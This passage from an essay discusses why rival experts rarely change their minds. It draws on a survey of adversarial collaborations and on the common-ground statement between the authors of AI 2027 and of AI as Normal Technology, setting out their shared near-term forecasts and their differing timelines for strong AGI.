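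The best evidence of motivated reasoning comes from adversarial collaborations in other fields, mostly psychology and economics. Calvin Isch, Philip Tetlock and Cory Clark questioned 29 scholars from 13 such projects for *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*. Only about 34% clearly reported that they or their opponents had updated their beliefs, and most of the rest said it was complicated.

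When asked who had changed their views, scholars said either that both sides had shifted about equally or that their opponents had moved closer to them. Five complained that their opponents hadn't moved far enough. Nobody said that the results favoured the other side, though at least a few people probably would have if everyone had judged the results fairly.

There are more innocent explanations. Only 29 of the 87 people contacted took part, and scholars whose theories did badly may not have answered. All the projects had also reached or nearly reached publication, so the survey missed collaborations that broke down. Several respondents said the experiments had shown that each theory held under different conditions, which would have given neither side a reason to abandon its theory. A moderator of several projects had never seen anyone change their mind entirely, but said the results hadn't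 yet warranted it.

Unlike the people arguing about AI, these scholars could design an experiment together and look at the result. One team discovered that a decision in its own analysis had partly caused the conflict with the existing theory. If rivals rarely abandon their theories even after a joint experiment, it is less surprising that eight weeks of discussion without one changed so little. Their reluctance also suggests that such stubbornness isn't peculiar to debates about AI.

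### Agreement about the next few years

Forecasters usually discover their mistakes once the outcome is known. In the Good Judgment competition, the average question stayed open for 214 days, so participants could learn within a year which of their habits worked. Tetlock and colleagues have found that experts can beat simple extrapolation on some questions over 25 years, though their forecasts are much less accurate than those over two years. Nobody can yet check a forecast about extinction by 2100, so someone with a poor method can keep using it indefinitely.

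Short-run questions help resolve a long-run disagreement only if the two sides assign different probabilities to the possible answers. Suppose both sides give an 80% chance that AI will match experts on some test by 2028. Either result would then be equally likely whichever side is right about the long run, so it should not change their disagreement.

Two groups of writers were in almost this position. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, which argues that AI will spread gradually, as electricity and the internet did. At a two-day workshop in July 2025, members of both groups looked for near-term questions they strongly disagreed on and were surprised to find none.

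In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025) set out what they agreed on, with the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini writing the first draft. They expected AI to match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks within a few years, but thought it might still fail in 2029 at everyday tasks such as booking a flight. They all considered alignment unsolved, opposed giving current AI systems control of critical infrastructure, and supported independent audits and protection for whistleblowers.

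Their longer-run forecasts still differed. The statement, published in the magazine Asterisk in November 2025, defines "strong AGI" as AI that can do virtually everything the best people can, but faster and more cheaply. Its median dates for strong AGI are 2030 for Kokotajlo, 2033 for Larsen and 2035 for Lifland. Kapoor and Narayanan expected people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years. They thought AI would need long experience of the real world to become that capable, which would limit how fast it could improve.

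In *AI 2027*, by contrast, progress accelerates sharply once AI can automate AI research. AI Futures Project, replying to Kapoor and Narayanan in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, calls this the biggest disagreement and a "paradigmatic" one. It predicts that such a loop of self-improvement will begin within two to ten years and overturn calculations about what AI can't do.

The statement is evidence that the two groups agree on some points, but not that talking brought them closer, because nobody recorded how far apart they were beforehand. Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland had lengthened their timelines by two to four years since publishing *AI 2027*, but they attributed this to events and a better forecasting model, not to their opponents' arguments.

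Forecasts can also be wrong when both groups agree on them. Both expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, which already looks too cautious after AI's mathematical results in 2026. Because both groups made the same mistake, the mistake does little to show which of them is right about the following decades. Kapoor and colleagues said they were working together on measurements that would distinguish the two futures they predict before either arrives.
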